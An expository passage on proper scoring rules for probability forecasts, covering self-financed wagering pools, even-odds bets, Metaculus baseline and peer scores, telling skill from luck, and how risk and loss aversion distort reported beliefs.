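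### Betting a score against the average score

Honest play in the Blotto game is best only against an honest rival who knows the same probabilities. In a different pool, a risk-neutral player does best by reporting honestly, whatever her rivals report. Lambert and colleagues (2014) derive this pool from the parimutuel pool in two steps.

Let *q* be the share of the pool on the outcome that occurs. In an ordinary pool, a winning credit earns a profit of 1/*q* − 1 and a losing credit loses 1. Dividing by *q* makes Ana's best bet depend on other people's stakes, so the first step is to multiply every profit and loss by *q*. A winning credit then earns 1 − *q* and a losing credit loses *q*. Ana now does best to back the outcome she thinks most likely, whatever the others do, but she would make the same bet whether she was 60% or 90% sure.

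The second step lets players state a probability. In the modified pool, each player's profit per credit is 1 if she was right or 0 if she was wrong, minus the stake-weighted average of everyone's ones and zeros. Replacing the ones and zeros with a proper score gives the rule in Lambert and colleagues' 2008 paper:

profit = stake × (own score − average score)

The average weights each player's score by her stake. Scores must lie between 0 and 1 so that nobody can lose more than she staked.

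Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast whether next month will have 5 to 14 rainy days. Each forecast receives a quadratic score from 0 to 1.

| Player | Stake | Forecast | Profit with 5-14 days | Profit otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 70% | +3.25 | −1.75 |
| Ben | 30 | 40% | −6.15 | +8.85 |
| Carla | 20 | 90% | +2.90 | −7.10 |

If the month has 5 to 14 rainy days, the scores are 0.91, 0.64 and 0.99, and the weighted average is 0.845. Ana earns 50 × (0.91 − 0.845) = 3.25 credits.

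The profits add up to zero in both columns, as they always do. By the definition of a weighted average, the sum of each player's stake times their score equals the total stake times the weighted average score. The organiser therefore pays out exactly what the players put in, whereas an ordinary scoring rule needs outside funding.

Ana earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. Her own score counts toward the players' average score in proportion to her share of the stakes, here one half, so her profit is 50 × (1 − ½) times her own score, minus an amount that depends only on the others. Her forecast doesn't affect that amount, and the rest is a positive multiple of a proper score, which is highest on average when she reports honestly. Reporting her true belief of 70% earns her 1.75 credits on average, while reporting 80% earns her 1.50.

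Ana's stake now determines how much she risks, and her forecast separately gives her probability. In a parimutuel pool, a bet of 50 credits might mean either that a player has a strong belief or that she has many credits.

Lambert and colleagues proved that, among rules whose payouts vary smoothly, essentially only rules of this form have all five of these properties: they balance the budget, treat all players alike, make honest reporting the best strategy, give players no reason to split their stakes among fake accounts, and never let one player's improved forecast raise another's expected profit.

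A player therefore cannot win more than she staked, whereas a parimutuel bet can return many times the stake. Most profits are far smaller than this, because players' scores tend to be close together. Ana stakes 50 credits and wins 3.25, and Lambert and colleagues worry that such small transfers give people little reason to take part. They suggest a variant that divides the whole pool in proportion to stake times score. This allows unlimited returns, but honest reporting is then only approximately the best strategy, and only when there are many players.

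### Certain profits and changing minds

Ana can guarantee a profit if she can predict the other forecasts. Ben and Carla's stake-weighted average forecast is 60%. If Ana also reports 60%, she earns 1.50 credits whether or not the month has 5 to 14 rainy days. Any report between 54% and 64% guarantees her some profit. Reporting her true belief of 70% earns more on average, but she could lose 1.75 credits, so a cautious player might hide her belief and take the certain gain.

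Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that these guaranteed profits are available whenever the other players disagree, so rewards may go to players who are not the best informed. The researchers suggest changing the rule so that the organiser can collect this money instead.

The honesty proof also assumes that players do not change their beliefs in response to each other's bets. All three players in the example can expect to gain only because they disagree. If they shared the same starting assumptions and reasoned perfectly about each other, Ana would treat Ben's willingness to bet as evidence, and there might be no bet that both wanted.

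Lambert and colleagues found in 2014 that players who learn from each other have a slight incentive to misreport, because the total stake can be related to the outcome. Ana's score counts for more when the pool is large. If people tend to stake more before wet months, she gains a little by overstating the chance of rain. The bias shrinks towards zero as each player's share of the pool does.

### Even odds for two people

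With two players and equal stakes, each player's profit is half her stake times the difference between her score and the other player's. Bettors call this version even odds, and it suits friends who disagree and want a fair bet. They agree on a maximum bet, then each states a probability. Whoever has the worse quadratic score pays the other the maximum times the difference in scores.

The forum post *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* gives an example with a maximum payment of $10. Artem thinks rain tomorrow is 80% likely and Baani thinks it is 60% likely. If it rains, Baani pays Artem 10 × (0.4² − 0.2²) = $1.20. If it doesn't, Artem pays Baani 10 × (0.8² − 0.6²) = $2.80. Each expects to gain $0.40 by their own estimate. In general, each expects to gain the maximum payment times the square of the gap between their probabilities, so the bet is equally attractive to both.

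The more obvious method, betting at the average of the two probabilities, rewards lying. Here the average is 70%, so Artem risks the full $10 against Baani's $4.29. If he hears Baani's 60% and claims to believe 65%, the average falls to 62.5% and Baani puts up $6. Given his real belief of 80%, Artem's expected profit rises from $1.43 to $2.80. Under even odds, the same lie lowers his expected profit from $0.40 to about $0.18, because moving towards Baani's forecast gets him better odds but shrinks the bet.

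That protection fails if the players adjust the amounts afterwards. After claiming 65%, Artem might complain that the stakes are too small and propose multiplying them by ten. Baani has no obvious reason to object, since her expected profit also grows tenfold. But Artem now expects to gain about $1.75, more than four times what he would have expected from answering honestly. The players therefore need to fix the maximum before either of them names a probability, and stick to the amounts that the formula gives. Those amounts are often only about a quarter of the maximum, so the post suggests setting the maximum at four times what the players would normally want to win or lose.

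## Scoring players against a baseline

A player's total is hard to judge until you know what someone with no knowledge would have scored. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) describes an online contest in which players gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw in each of the tournament's 64 matches. They earned between 0 and 100 points a match on a rescaled quadratic score, for a possible total of 6,400. The best forecaster finished with 4,650 points. Giving every result a one-third chance in every match, which takes no knowledge of football, would have earned 4,267 points and ranked 59th on a list of 71.

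The logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so even an excellent forecaster's total raw log score keeps falling. People found this unintuitive, according to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

An organiser can solve both problems by choosing a baseline, a reference forecast that earns zero. A player's score is then positive if she did better than the baseline and negative if she did worse. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that a single score provides hardly any information about a forecaster without such a reference.

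### Equal chances as the zero point

The simplest baseline gives every outcome the same probability. With *N* outcomes, that is 1/*N* each, so the baseline's log score is log(1/*N*) whatever happens. If Ana gave the actual outcome a probability of *p*, her score minus the baseline's is

log *p* − log(1/*N*) = log(*N* × *p*)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score in bits. One bit means that she gave the actual outcome twice the baseline's probability.

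Ana has four ranges, so she multiplies each of her probabilities by 4 and takes the logarithm. She scores −1.32 bits if the month has 0-4 rainy days, +0.68 for 5-9, +0.26 for 10-14 and −0.32 for 15 or more. Her expected score, by her own probabilities, is +0.15 bits.

The numbers inside the logarithms, 0.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, are also the factors by which her bankroll changed in the repeated credit game, where a winning range returned 4 credits per credit placed on it and she divided her credits in proportion to her beliefs. Her baseline score is therefore the logarithm of her bankroll multiplier. An average of 0.15 bits a round means her bankroll typically grows by a factor of 2^0.15 = 1.11 a round, the same 11% growth she had in that game.

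As in Kelly's game, when the odds include no margin, the logarithm of a player's multiplier is her log score minus the house's. An organiser who runs a credit game at house odds is therefore already scoring players against the house and needs no separate formula. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) concludes that a player who consistently has a better log score than her rival can expect her wealth to grow at the rival's expense.

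This works only for players who divide their whole bankroll in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who puts everything on 5-9 days is scored as if she were certain of it, even if she thought it only 40% likely.

A house margin also lowers everyone's score by a fixed amount. If the return falls from 4 to 3.6 and Ana still stakes everything in proportion, each multiplier shrinks by a tenth, which lowers her score by 0.152 bits a round. That is nearly all of her expected gain of 0.154 bits.

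Monash University in Melbourne has run a football tipping competition since 1995, and one version of it uses this score. A tipper who gives a team 70% gains 0.485 bits if it wins and loses 0.737 if it doesn't. In a draw, the tipper gets the average of the two scores, so every tip except 50% loses points. *Is That A Good Probability Score?*, on the website Matter of Stats, uses the same formula for two outcomes. It adds 1 to the logarithm because it considers it "cruel" to make a predictor strive for a perfect score of zero.

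### Points that beginners can follow

In the 1960s, de Finetti ran a football contest at the University of Rome in which students and staff stated probabilities. The news site FiveThirtyEight opened a similar game on American football in 2017, and Inácio and his co-authors modelled their World Cup site on it. Games like these need points that newcomers can understand at a glance.

One common scale gives 0 points for a 50% forecast, 25 for being certain and right, and −75 for being certain and wrong. The formula is 25 − 100 × (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always has a penalty of 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the formula subtracts the player's penalty from that of a 50% forecast. The rules of TNG's pick 'em contest, a small competition on National Football League games, give an example. A player who enters a 10% chance for the team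 that the contest's model favours gains 24 points if the team loses, while the model loses 7.5. If the team wins, she loses 56 and the model gains 6.5. The model's points imply that its forecast for the team was 57%, so the player risked a large loss by disagreeing with it.

The ProbabilityFootball contest multiplied the same scale by four. According to *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), a 51% forecast earned 3.96 points if right and lost 4.04 if wrong. A 99% forecast earned 99.96 or lost 292.04. The site advised players to enter the probabilities they believed. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012) reports that the NFL competition had 2,231 participants in 2004.

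Greenberg's *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) presents a rule designed for an app that trains people to judge their own confidence. The user picks an answer and states how sure she is. The usual quadratic score is positive whenever she gave the correct one of two answers a probability of at least 29%, so she can gain points for a wrong answer. This confused users Greenberg tested. His rule takes the log score, subtracts what a random guesser would have scored, and rescales the result so that the best possible answer earns 10 points. It caps confidence at 99%, which limits the worst loss to 57.27 points on a question with two answers.

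Suppose the app asks Ana which of her four ranges will occur. She picks 5-9 days and gives it a 40% chance, while a random guess would have a 25% chance of being right. If she is right, she earns 10 × log(0.40/0.25) / log(0.99/0.25) = 3.4 points. If she is wrong, her score is based on the 60% chance she gave to being wrong and the random guesser's 75%, and she loses 1.6 points. If her 40% is accurate, she earns 0.4 points on average.

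Even with Greenberg's cap, one wrong answer at 99% cancels almost six perfect ones. For questions that ask for a range of numbers, he also gave up properness, the guarantee that honest answers have the best expected score. He did so because the standard proper rules for ranges can take points from a player even when the true number falls inside her range. His evidence about what confuses people comes from testing his own app, and he publishes no figures for it.

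BitBets is a scoring rule for pen and paper. It offers a player a series of bets on her answer, each of which wins 1 point if she is right. If she is wrong, the first loses 1 point, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. She should take the first bet only if she is more than 1/2 sure, the second only above 2/3, the third only above 4/5 and the fourth only above 8/9. Her score is the sum of all the bets she takes. Ana is 70% sure of her answer, 5 to 14 rainy days, so she takes the first two bets, which together gain 2 points if she is right and lose 3 if she is wrong. The third would lose her half a point on average, because 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50. An organiser can let beginners take only the first few bets and raise the limit as they improve.

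The table shows what each rule pays for Ana's 70% forecast, including Metaculus's baseline score.

| Rule | 50% forecast | 70%, right | 70%, wrong | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/−75 scale | 0 | +16 | −24 | +25 | −75 |
| Greenberg's rule | 0 | +4.9 | −7.5 | +10 | −57.3 |
| BitBets, up to four bets | 0 | +2 | −3 | +4 | −15 |
| Metaculus baseline score | 0 | +49 | −74 | +99.9 | −897 |

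Under every rule, a player who answers 70% risks about 3 points for every 2 she could win. The rules differ much more near certainty, where the largest loss is three times the largest gain on the 25/−75 scale and about nine times on Metaculus.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus rescales the log baseline score so that a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question earns 100 points. The formula is 100 × log(*N* × *p*) / log *N*. Ana's four ranges would score −66, +34, +13 or −16, with an average of +8 when weighted by her probabilities. Metaculus limits probabilities on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the losses finite. As of November 2023, the median baseline score on those questions was +17.

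The log score is proper, so exaggerating lowers a player's expected score here too. In the site's example, someone who believes an event is 80% likely averages about +28 if she enters 80% and about +21 if she enters 90%.

Metaculus averages scores over time, because people can change their forecasts while a question is open. Suppose a question stays open for five days and the event happens. A player who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80% on the next four, scores 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Some questions can close early, such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can be answered "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. If only the days before the landing counted, a player could gain by entering nearly 100% at the start and lowering it later. Metaculus therefore gives everyone zero for the days between an early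 answer and the planned closing date, and includes those zeros in the average.

The peer score uses the other players as the baseline. A player's peer score is 100 times the difference between her log score (using natural logarithms) and the average log score of the other players. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla give probabilities of 70%, 40% and 90% that there will be 5 to 14 rainy days, as they did in the betting pool.

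| Player | Forecast | Peer score with 5-14 days | Peer score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | +15.4 | +20.3 |
| Ben | 40% | −68.5 | +124.2 |
| Carla | 90% | +53.1 | −144.5 |

The scores in each column add up to zero, apart from rounding. Ana gains whatever the weather, as she could in the pool, because her forecast is between Ben's and Carla's. A positive peer score on one question is therefore weak evidence that she knew something about it.

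In tournaments, Metaculus ranks players by the sum of their peer scores. Each player with a positive total receives a share of the prize proportional to the square of that total. Such prizes can distort forecasts, but that problem is separate from the choice of baseline.

### Which forecast should earn zero

A baseline of equal chances is easy to explain and needs no data, but it can be too easy to beat. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a player who always says 10% has an average quadratic penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who always says 50%. On the 25/−75 scale, she would average 16 points a day by knowing only how often it rains.

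Past frequencies remove that advantage if the organiser has reliable records. The house line also reflects current information, and the crowd's forecast includes whatever the other players know. The next table shows Ana's score in bits against each of the four baselines. The past records are invented, the house line comes from the game that paid 5, 2, 5 and 10 credits, and the crowd is the one that bet 1,000 credits in the parimutuel pool.

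| Baseline | Its probabilities | 0-4 days | 5-9 days | 10-14 days | 15 or more | Ana's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 25, 25, 25, 25 | −1.32 | +0.68 | +0.26 | −0.32 | +0.15 |
| Past records | 15, 45, 25, 15 | −0.58 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.42 | +0.04 |
| House line | 20, 50, 20, 10 | −1.00 | −0.32 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.15 |
| Crowd | 10, 50, 30, 10 | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.07 |

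If the month has 5 to 9 rainy days, Ana beats the equal-chances baseline but loses to the other three, which gave that range a higher probability than she did.

All the expected scores are positive because Ana calculates them with her own probabilities, and anyone who disagrees with a baseline expects to beat it. If the house line is right, she will average −0.14 bits against it, not the +0.15 she expects.

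Giving every result an equal chance can outscore many forecasters. MacKay describes the prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at the University of York holds for football championships. In the 2010 World Cup, equal chances would have earned an average quadratic penalty of 0.333 a match. Using the historical frequencies, about 24% for a draw and 38% for each team, would have lowered it to 0.327. The winner's penalty was 0.298, and about half of the top 15 to 20 forecasters did worse than equal chances. Overconfidence probably explains many of those scores, since a player who gives every result the same probability is never penalized for being too sure.

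Bookmakers are harder to beat. In the 2018 contest, an average of the forecasts from the three best betting websites tied for third place with FiveThirtyEight's model. The average of the players' own forecasts placed about twelfth.

An organiser who uses the crowd as the baseline can compare a player with the crowd's average score or with the score of its average forecast. SportsPredict's *Scoring FAQ* describes a football game that uses the average score. A player whose penalty is 0.202 when the field's average is 0.450 earns (0.450 − 0.202) × 100 = 24.8 points. The average forecast is a stricter baseline. Ana, Ben and Carla's average forecast is 66.7%, whose quadratic penalty is 0.111 if the month has 5 to 14 rainy days and 0.444 otherwise. The average of their own penalties is 0.153 or 0.487. The average forecast's penalty is 0.042 lower in both cases. That difference is the variance of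 the three forecasts, so it disappears only when everybody agrees. This is why Metaculus's crowd forecast usually earns a positive peer score, and why many Metaculus tournaments hide that forecast at first to stop people copying it.

### Subtracting a baseline and dividing by one

Subtracting a baseline's score keeps a proper rule proper, for the same reason that subtracting the other players' scores did in the betting pool. Ana's forecast cannot change the amount subtracted, so the same report still has the highest average score. This is true even if the baseline's score depends on the outcome, as the house line's does.

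Dividing by the baseline's penalty is riskier. Forecasters often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the player's penalty divided by the baseline's, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The rule is still proper if the divisor is fixed in advance, such as 0.25 for equal chances on a yes-or-no question. MacKay warns that it can become improper if the baseline gives the outcomes unequal chances and the divisor is its score on the events that happened.

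Suppose the question is whether next month will have 15 or more rainy days. Ana thinks this is 20% likely, and the house line is 10%. The house's quadratic penalty is 0.9² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Ana's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of her penalty to the house's, so the same error counts 81 times as heavily if the event doesn't happen. Her best response is therefore to report a probability close to zero. If she reports her true belief of 20%, her average skill score is 1 − (0.20 × 0.64/0.81 + 0.80 × 0.04/0.01) = −2.36. If she reports 0.3%, it is about +0.75.

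With subtraction, her honest forecast beats the house by 0.01 on average, which is the square of the gap between their probabilities. Saying 0.3% would leave her about 0.03 behind the house. An organiser can reduce the distortion from division by summing the baseline's penalties over many questions before dividing, because one outcome then changes the total very little.

Dividing by a fixed number causes a different problem when an organiser compares players in different places. The baseline penalty is 0.25 in a town where it rains on half the days and 0.09 in the dry town. Dividing by these makes the same forecasting error count 2.8 times as much in the dry town, and also widens the gaps between good and bad forecasters there. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments on different sets of events.

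### Well calibrated, with a score of zero

A player is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but her baseline score is log₂(2 × 0.5) = 0 on every flip. Decker (2026) similarly argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a sports market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and reveal nothing.

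Nobody can average more than zero on a fair coin, but suppose the flipper chooses at random before each flip between two bent coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Ben cannot tell the coins apart and says 50% every time. He is still calibrated, since half of all the flips land heads, and he still scores zero. Carla recognises the coins and says 80% or 20% accordingly. She is also calibrated, but she earns an average of 9 points a flip on the 25/−75 scale, or 0.28 bits a flip with logarithmic scoring.

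MacKay splits the average quadratic penalty into three parts, which show why Ben and Carla score differently. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution is the average squared distance between the overall frequency and the frequency within each group of identical forecasts, and it lowers the penalty. Reliability is the average squared distance between the forecasts and those group frequencies. It measures miscalibration, so it raises the penalty. Ben and Carla both have a reliability of 0. Ben's resolution is also 0, so his penalty is 0.25. Carla's resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, so her penalty is 0.16.

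A third player, Dan, also recognises the coins but says 99% or 1%. He has Carla's resolution, but his overconfidence adds 0.19² = 0.036 to his penalty. He earns 5.4 points a flip on the 25/−75 scale and finishes ahead of Ben, but under the log score he averages −0.34 bits and finishes behind him. Both rules are proper and would rank an honest Carla first, but they give opposite rankings of Dan, a badly calibrated expert, and Ben, who is calibrated but knows nothing.

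### How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If every event is 50% likely, the perfect forecaster's quadratic penalty is always 0.25. The other forecaster says 40% or 60% and gets a penalty of 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome, for an average of 0.26. She is 0.01 worse on average, but on any single question she does either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse.

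Averaging over *N* questions divides the typical swing by the square root of *N*. After 100 questions, the typical swing in the average is 0.01, as large as her disadvantage, and she has a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400 questions, the swing is 0.005 and her chance falls to about 2%.

In practice, organisers never know the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two players directly. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average penalties over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02, or 200 points in total on the 25/−75 scale, before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won the 2010 York tournament by 0.002 a match over 64 matches, and thinks he probably got lucky.

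Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed number of percentage points, up or down at random. A contestant with 10-point errors beat one with 15-point errors 78% of the time, and one with 20-point errors 92% of the time.

Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score, as if they were one entrant. The less accurate ones err in many different directions, and there are so many of them that some happen to err towards what occurs. In a tournament of 100 events that are all 50% likely, the perfect forecaster's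 total penalty is exactly 25, and Aldous estimates that the winner's would be about 23.

This paradox depends on having nearly perfect forecasters in the field. When Aldous raised everyone's errors by 15 points, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, though the very best won less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors. Real players read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts probably differ less from one another than his contestants' did.

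Inácio and his co-authors ran a similar test with real forecasts. They took the 57 complete sets of forecasts from their contest and simulated new match results, treating the winner's probabilities as the truth. The original winner came first in only 28% of 100,000 simulated tournaments and would have needed about 576 matches, or nine 64-match World Cups, to have a 95% chance of winning. When the researchers treated the third-placed forecast as the truth instead, it won 5.8% of the time and needed about 1,024 matches for the same chance.

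The choice of baseline also affects how long it takes to detect skill. If Ana's probabilities are right, her score against equal chances averages 0.15 bits a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.61. Her average lead would then reach twice its standard error after about 64 months. Her score against the past records would average only 0.04 bits a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so reaching the same threshold would take about 317 months, or 26 years.

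Asking about several towns each month would shorten the wait, but nearby towns share their weather, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate months. For this reason, Metaculus usually gives less weight to highly correlated questions in its tournaments.

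## When players gain by misstating their beliefs

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting best for a player who wants the highest average score and has nothing else at stake. But players may dislike risk, want to finish first, or have a stake in the event itself, like a café owner forecasting rainfall when a wet month would ruin the business. Most of these motives distort answers in a predictable direction, so an organiser can sometimes correct for them or choose a game that avoids the problem.

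### Caution flattens a division of credits

Suppose the organiser pays Ana by the quadratic score, scaled to pay between $0 and $50 as in Harrison and colleagues' experiment with red and white balls. Suppose also that Ana is cautious and values an extra dollar half as much when her payment is $40 as when it is $20. Her best division is then 13, 36, 29 and 22 instead of 10, 40, 30 and 20.

| Division | 0-4 days | 5-9 days | 10-14 days | 15 or more | Average |
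|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 10, 40, 30, 20 | $22.50 | $37.50 | $32.50 | $27.50 | $32.50 |
| Cautious: 13, 36, 29, 22 | $24.53 | $36.03 | $32.53 | $29.03 | $32.43 |
| Even: 25 on each | $31.25 | $31.25 | $31.25 | $31.25 | $31.25 |

Under the quadratic score, her best share of credits for each range is proportional to her probability for that range times the value she puts on an extra dollar if it occurs. A dollar is worth most to her in the driest months, when her payment is lowest, so she moves credits there from 5-9 days. This cautious division costs her less than 8 cents on average and raises her worst payment by $2. A more cautious player would move closer to 25 credits on each range. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, makes this the main objection to the quadratic score.

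She will flatten a stated probability in the same way if the organiser rewards it with the quadratic score, because it is the same bet in another form. An unrewarded probability carries no risk, so she has no reason to flatten it. Over-under and spread bets also give her no reason to misstate her beliefs if both sides pay the same.

An organiser can try to reverse the distortion by estimating each player's risk aversion from separate choices between lotteries. If he knew Ana's risk aversion exactly, he could multiply each of her shares by the corresponding payment and rescale, which gives 10%, 41%, 29% and 20%. If he thought that the value of a dollar fell with the square of her payment, he would overcorrect and estimate her belief in 5-9 days at 45%. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy warns that risk aversion varies with the stakes, the subject matter and the treatment of gains and losses,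 so a measurement from one setting may be of almost no use in another.

### Losses that hurt more than gains please

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining the same amount. Suppose Ana minds losing a credit twice as much as she enjoys winning one. At odds of 4, a risk-neutral player backs anything she thinks more than 25% likely. Ana bets only if 3*p* exceeds 2(1 − *p*), which requires a probability above 40%. She turns down the bet on 10-14 days, and an observer who ignored her loss aversion would conclude that she gave that range less than a 25% chance.

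Loss aversion therefore makes players hold back credits, and it does the most damage in games that let them stay out. At the usual sports-betting odds, risking 110 to win 100, Ana would need to be 69% sure of her side before betting, compared with 52.4% without loss aversion. If the rules force her to pick a side and both sides pay the same, she still picks the likelier one.

Scores with a baseline of zero have a similar problem, because a poor forecast shows up as a loss. On the scale from +25 to −75, a player with Ana's loss aversion does best to say 50% whenever her true belief is between 33% and 67%, and 54% when it is 70%. An organiser could add 75 points to every score so that nobody could fall below zero, but the baseline score for a 50% forecast would then be 75 instead of zero. Players might still treat that baseline as their starting point and feel anything less as a loss.

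### The same belief with a larger bankroll

Two players with identical beliefs can stake very different amounts if their bankrolls differ. MacKay gives the Kelly stake for an even-money bet on a coin as a share 2*p* − 1 of the player's bankroll, where *p* is the probability she assigns to heads. Someone who thinks heads is 60% likely would bet 20% of her bankroll, which is 200 credits out of 1,000 but only 20 out of 100.

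Comparing the share of their credits that players stake, instead of the number, removes the difference, but only if the organiser knows how each player sizes bets. A player who stakes half of what Kelly recommends would seem to believe 55%. Giving everyone a fresh 100 credits each round also works, but it removes the reason for dividing credits in proportion to beliefs. Unequal bankrolls distort parimutuel pools most, because players with more credits move the odds further. They don't affect directly reported probabilities, which have no stake attached.

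### Paying in chances of a prize

Caution and loss aversion both depend on there being many possible payments. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) allows only two, a larger prize and a smaller one that can be zero. The player's score sets her chance of getting the larger prize.

Suppose the prize is $8 and Ana reports a 70% chance of 5 to 14 rainy days. Her quadratic scores of 0.91 and 0.51 become a 91% chance of $8 if she is right and a 51% chance if she is wrong. An honest report gives her the best overall chance of the prize, just as it gave her the best average score. Cautious and reckless players both prefer $8 to nothing, so both want the highest chance of winning it.

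The organiser can avoid explaining squares by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 100. He pays Ana if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if the event doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one. If she reports 70, her chance of being paid is again 91% if the event happens and 51% if it doesn't.

The method assumes that Ana combines her own belief about the weather with the organiser's stated chances as if they were one kind of probability. Healy describes the experimental evidence for this assumption as "pretty negative", with scoring rules as an exception. He prefers a long list of choices. On each row Ana chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% on the top row to 100% on the bottom. One row is drawn at random to determine her payment. The list requires only that she prefer the better option on each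 row, and the row where she switches from the event to the stated chance gives her probability. Holt also recommends menus of choices, and calls both binarization and corrections for risk attitude "band-aid fixes" for the quadratic score.

### Errors that cost a few cents

The list of choices has its own drawback. It penalizes mistakes half as heavily as binarized scoring, which already penalizes them lightly. Under binarized scoring, a report that is 10 percentage points off lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by 1 percentage point, which is worth 8 cents, and a report 5 points off costs 2 cents.

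When penalties are small, players lose little by rounding to the nearest ten, accepting whatever the listed ranges suggest, or settling for 50%, though the penalties themselves do not push answers in any particular direction. This applies to both credit allocations and rewarded probabilities. An over-under bet at even money is no stricter, since a player who is 51% sure loses almost nothing on average by taking the wrong side.

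A different scoring rule cannot do much about this. Healy proves that, among rules that pay in chances of a fixed prize, the quadratic score makes the incentive to report truthfully as strong as possible at the belief where it is weakest. If the player's best chance of winning is plotted against her belief, from 0 to 1, the slope of the curve is her chance of winning if the event happens minus her chance if it doesn't, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The more the curve bends at a given belief, the more a small error there lowers her chance of winning. The slope can rise by at most 2 in total, which limits the total bending, and the quadratic score spreads that bending evenly. A rule that is stricter around 90% therefore has to be more lenient somewhere else. To make a 10-point error reduce expected winnings by $1 at every belief, the organiser needs a prize of $100.

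### When players see the exact incentives

Striking evidence against proper rules comes from an experiment in which participants only had to repeat a number they had been told. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them for the chance that the urn was red.

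The researchers paid every group by binarized scoring and told them all that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8. The groups differed in how much the students knew about the payments. The table shows how often the students gave a number other than the one on the screen.

| What students knew about the payments | All questions | True chance 50% | True chance 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
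|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the two random numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Most of the extra false answers erred towards 50%, and the average false answer was about 17 percentage points off. A fifth group began without the details but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

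The payments explain why students are drawn towards reporting 50%. A student who honestly reports an 80% chance that the urn is red has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. She seems to give up 5 percentage points to gain 15, but she gains the 15 only if the urn is blue, which she believes has a 20% chance. Reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and one student wrote that staying at 50% seemed the best way to make money. The researchers measured the students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict who misreported, so correcting for them would not have helped.

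The bias was large enough to reverse a conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why more men than women choose to compete in a tournament. When participants did not see the exact incentives, men put their own chance of coming first 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well, which helped explain why more men entered. This gap in confidence fell to 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants saw the incentives.

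Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. New experiments have been less supportive. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, asked students for the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20. Of the students who could see what each answer would pay under binarized scoring, 97% answered correctly, compared with 92% of those who could not. For a fair coin, the figures were 85% and 94%.

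The same students also worked in pairs and had to agree on an answer by chat, which recorded their reasoning. Under binarized scoring, 16 of 61 pairs tried out numbers to see the payoffs, and eight departed from a belief they had stated. They mostly did this when they had no idea of the answer. With a list of choices, three pairs tried out numbers and three departed from a stated belief. Healy and Kagel think the results depend on the screen. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider and watched their chances change, while Healy and Kagel's students typed a number. The slider alone cannot be the cause, since the Pittsburgh group without payment details used it too.

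Healy also objects that every proper rule has the lopsided trade-off that tempted the Pittsburgh students, so an organiser can leave it off the screen but cannot remove it. For 80% to be the best report for someone who believes 80%, a small move towards 50% must gain four times as much if the unlikely outcome happens as it loses if the likely one does.

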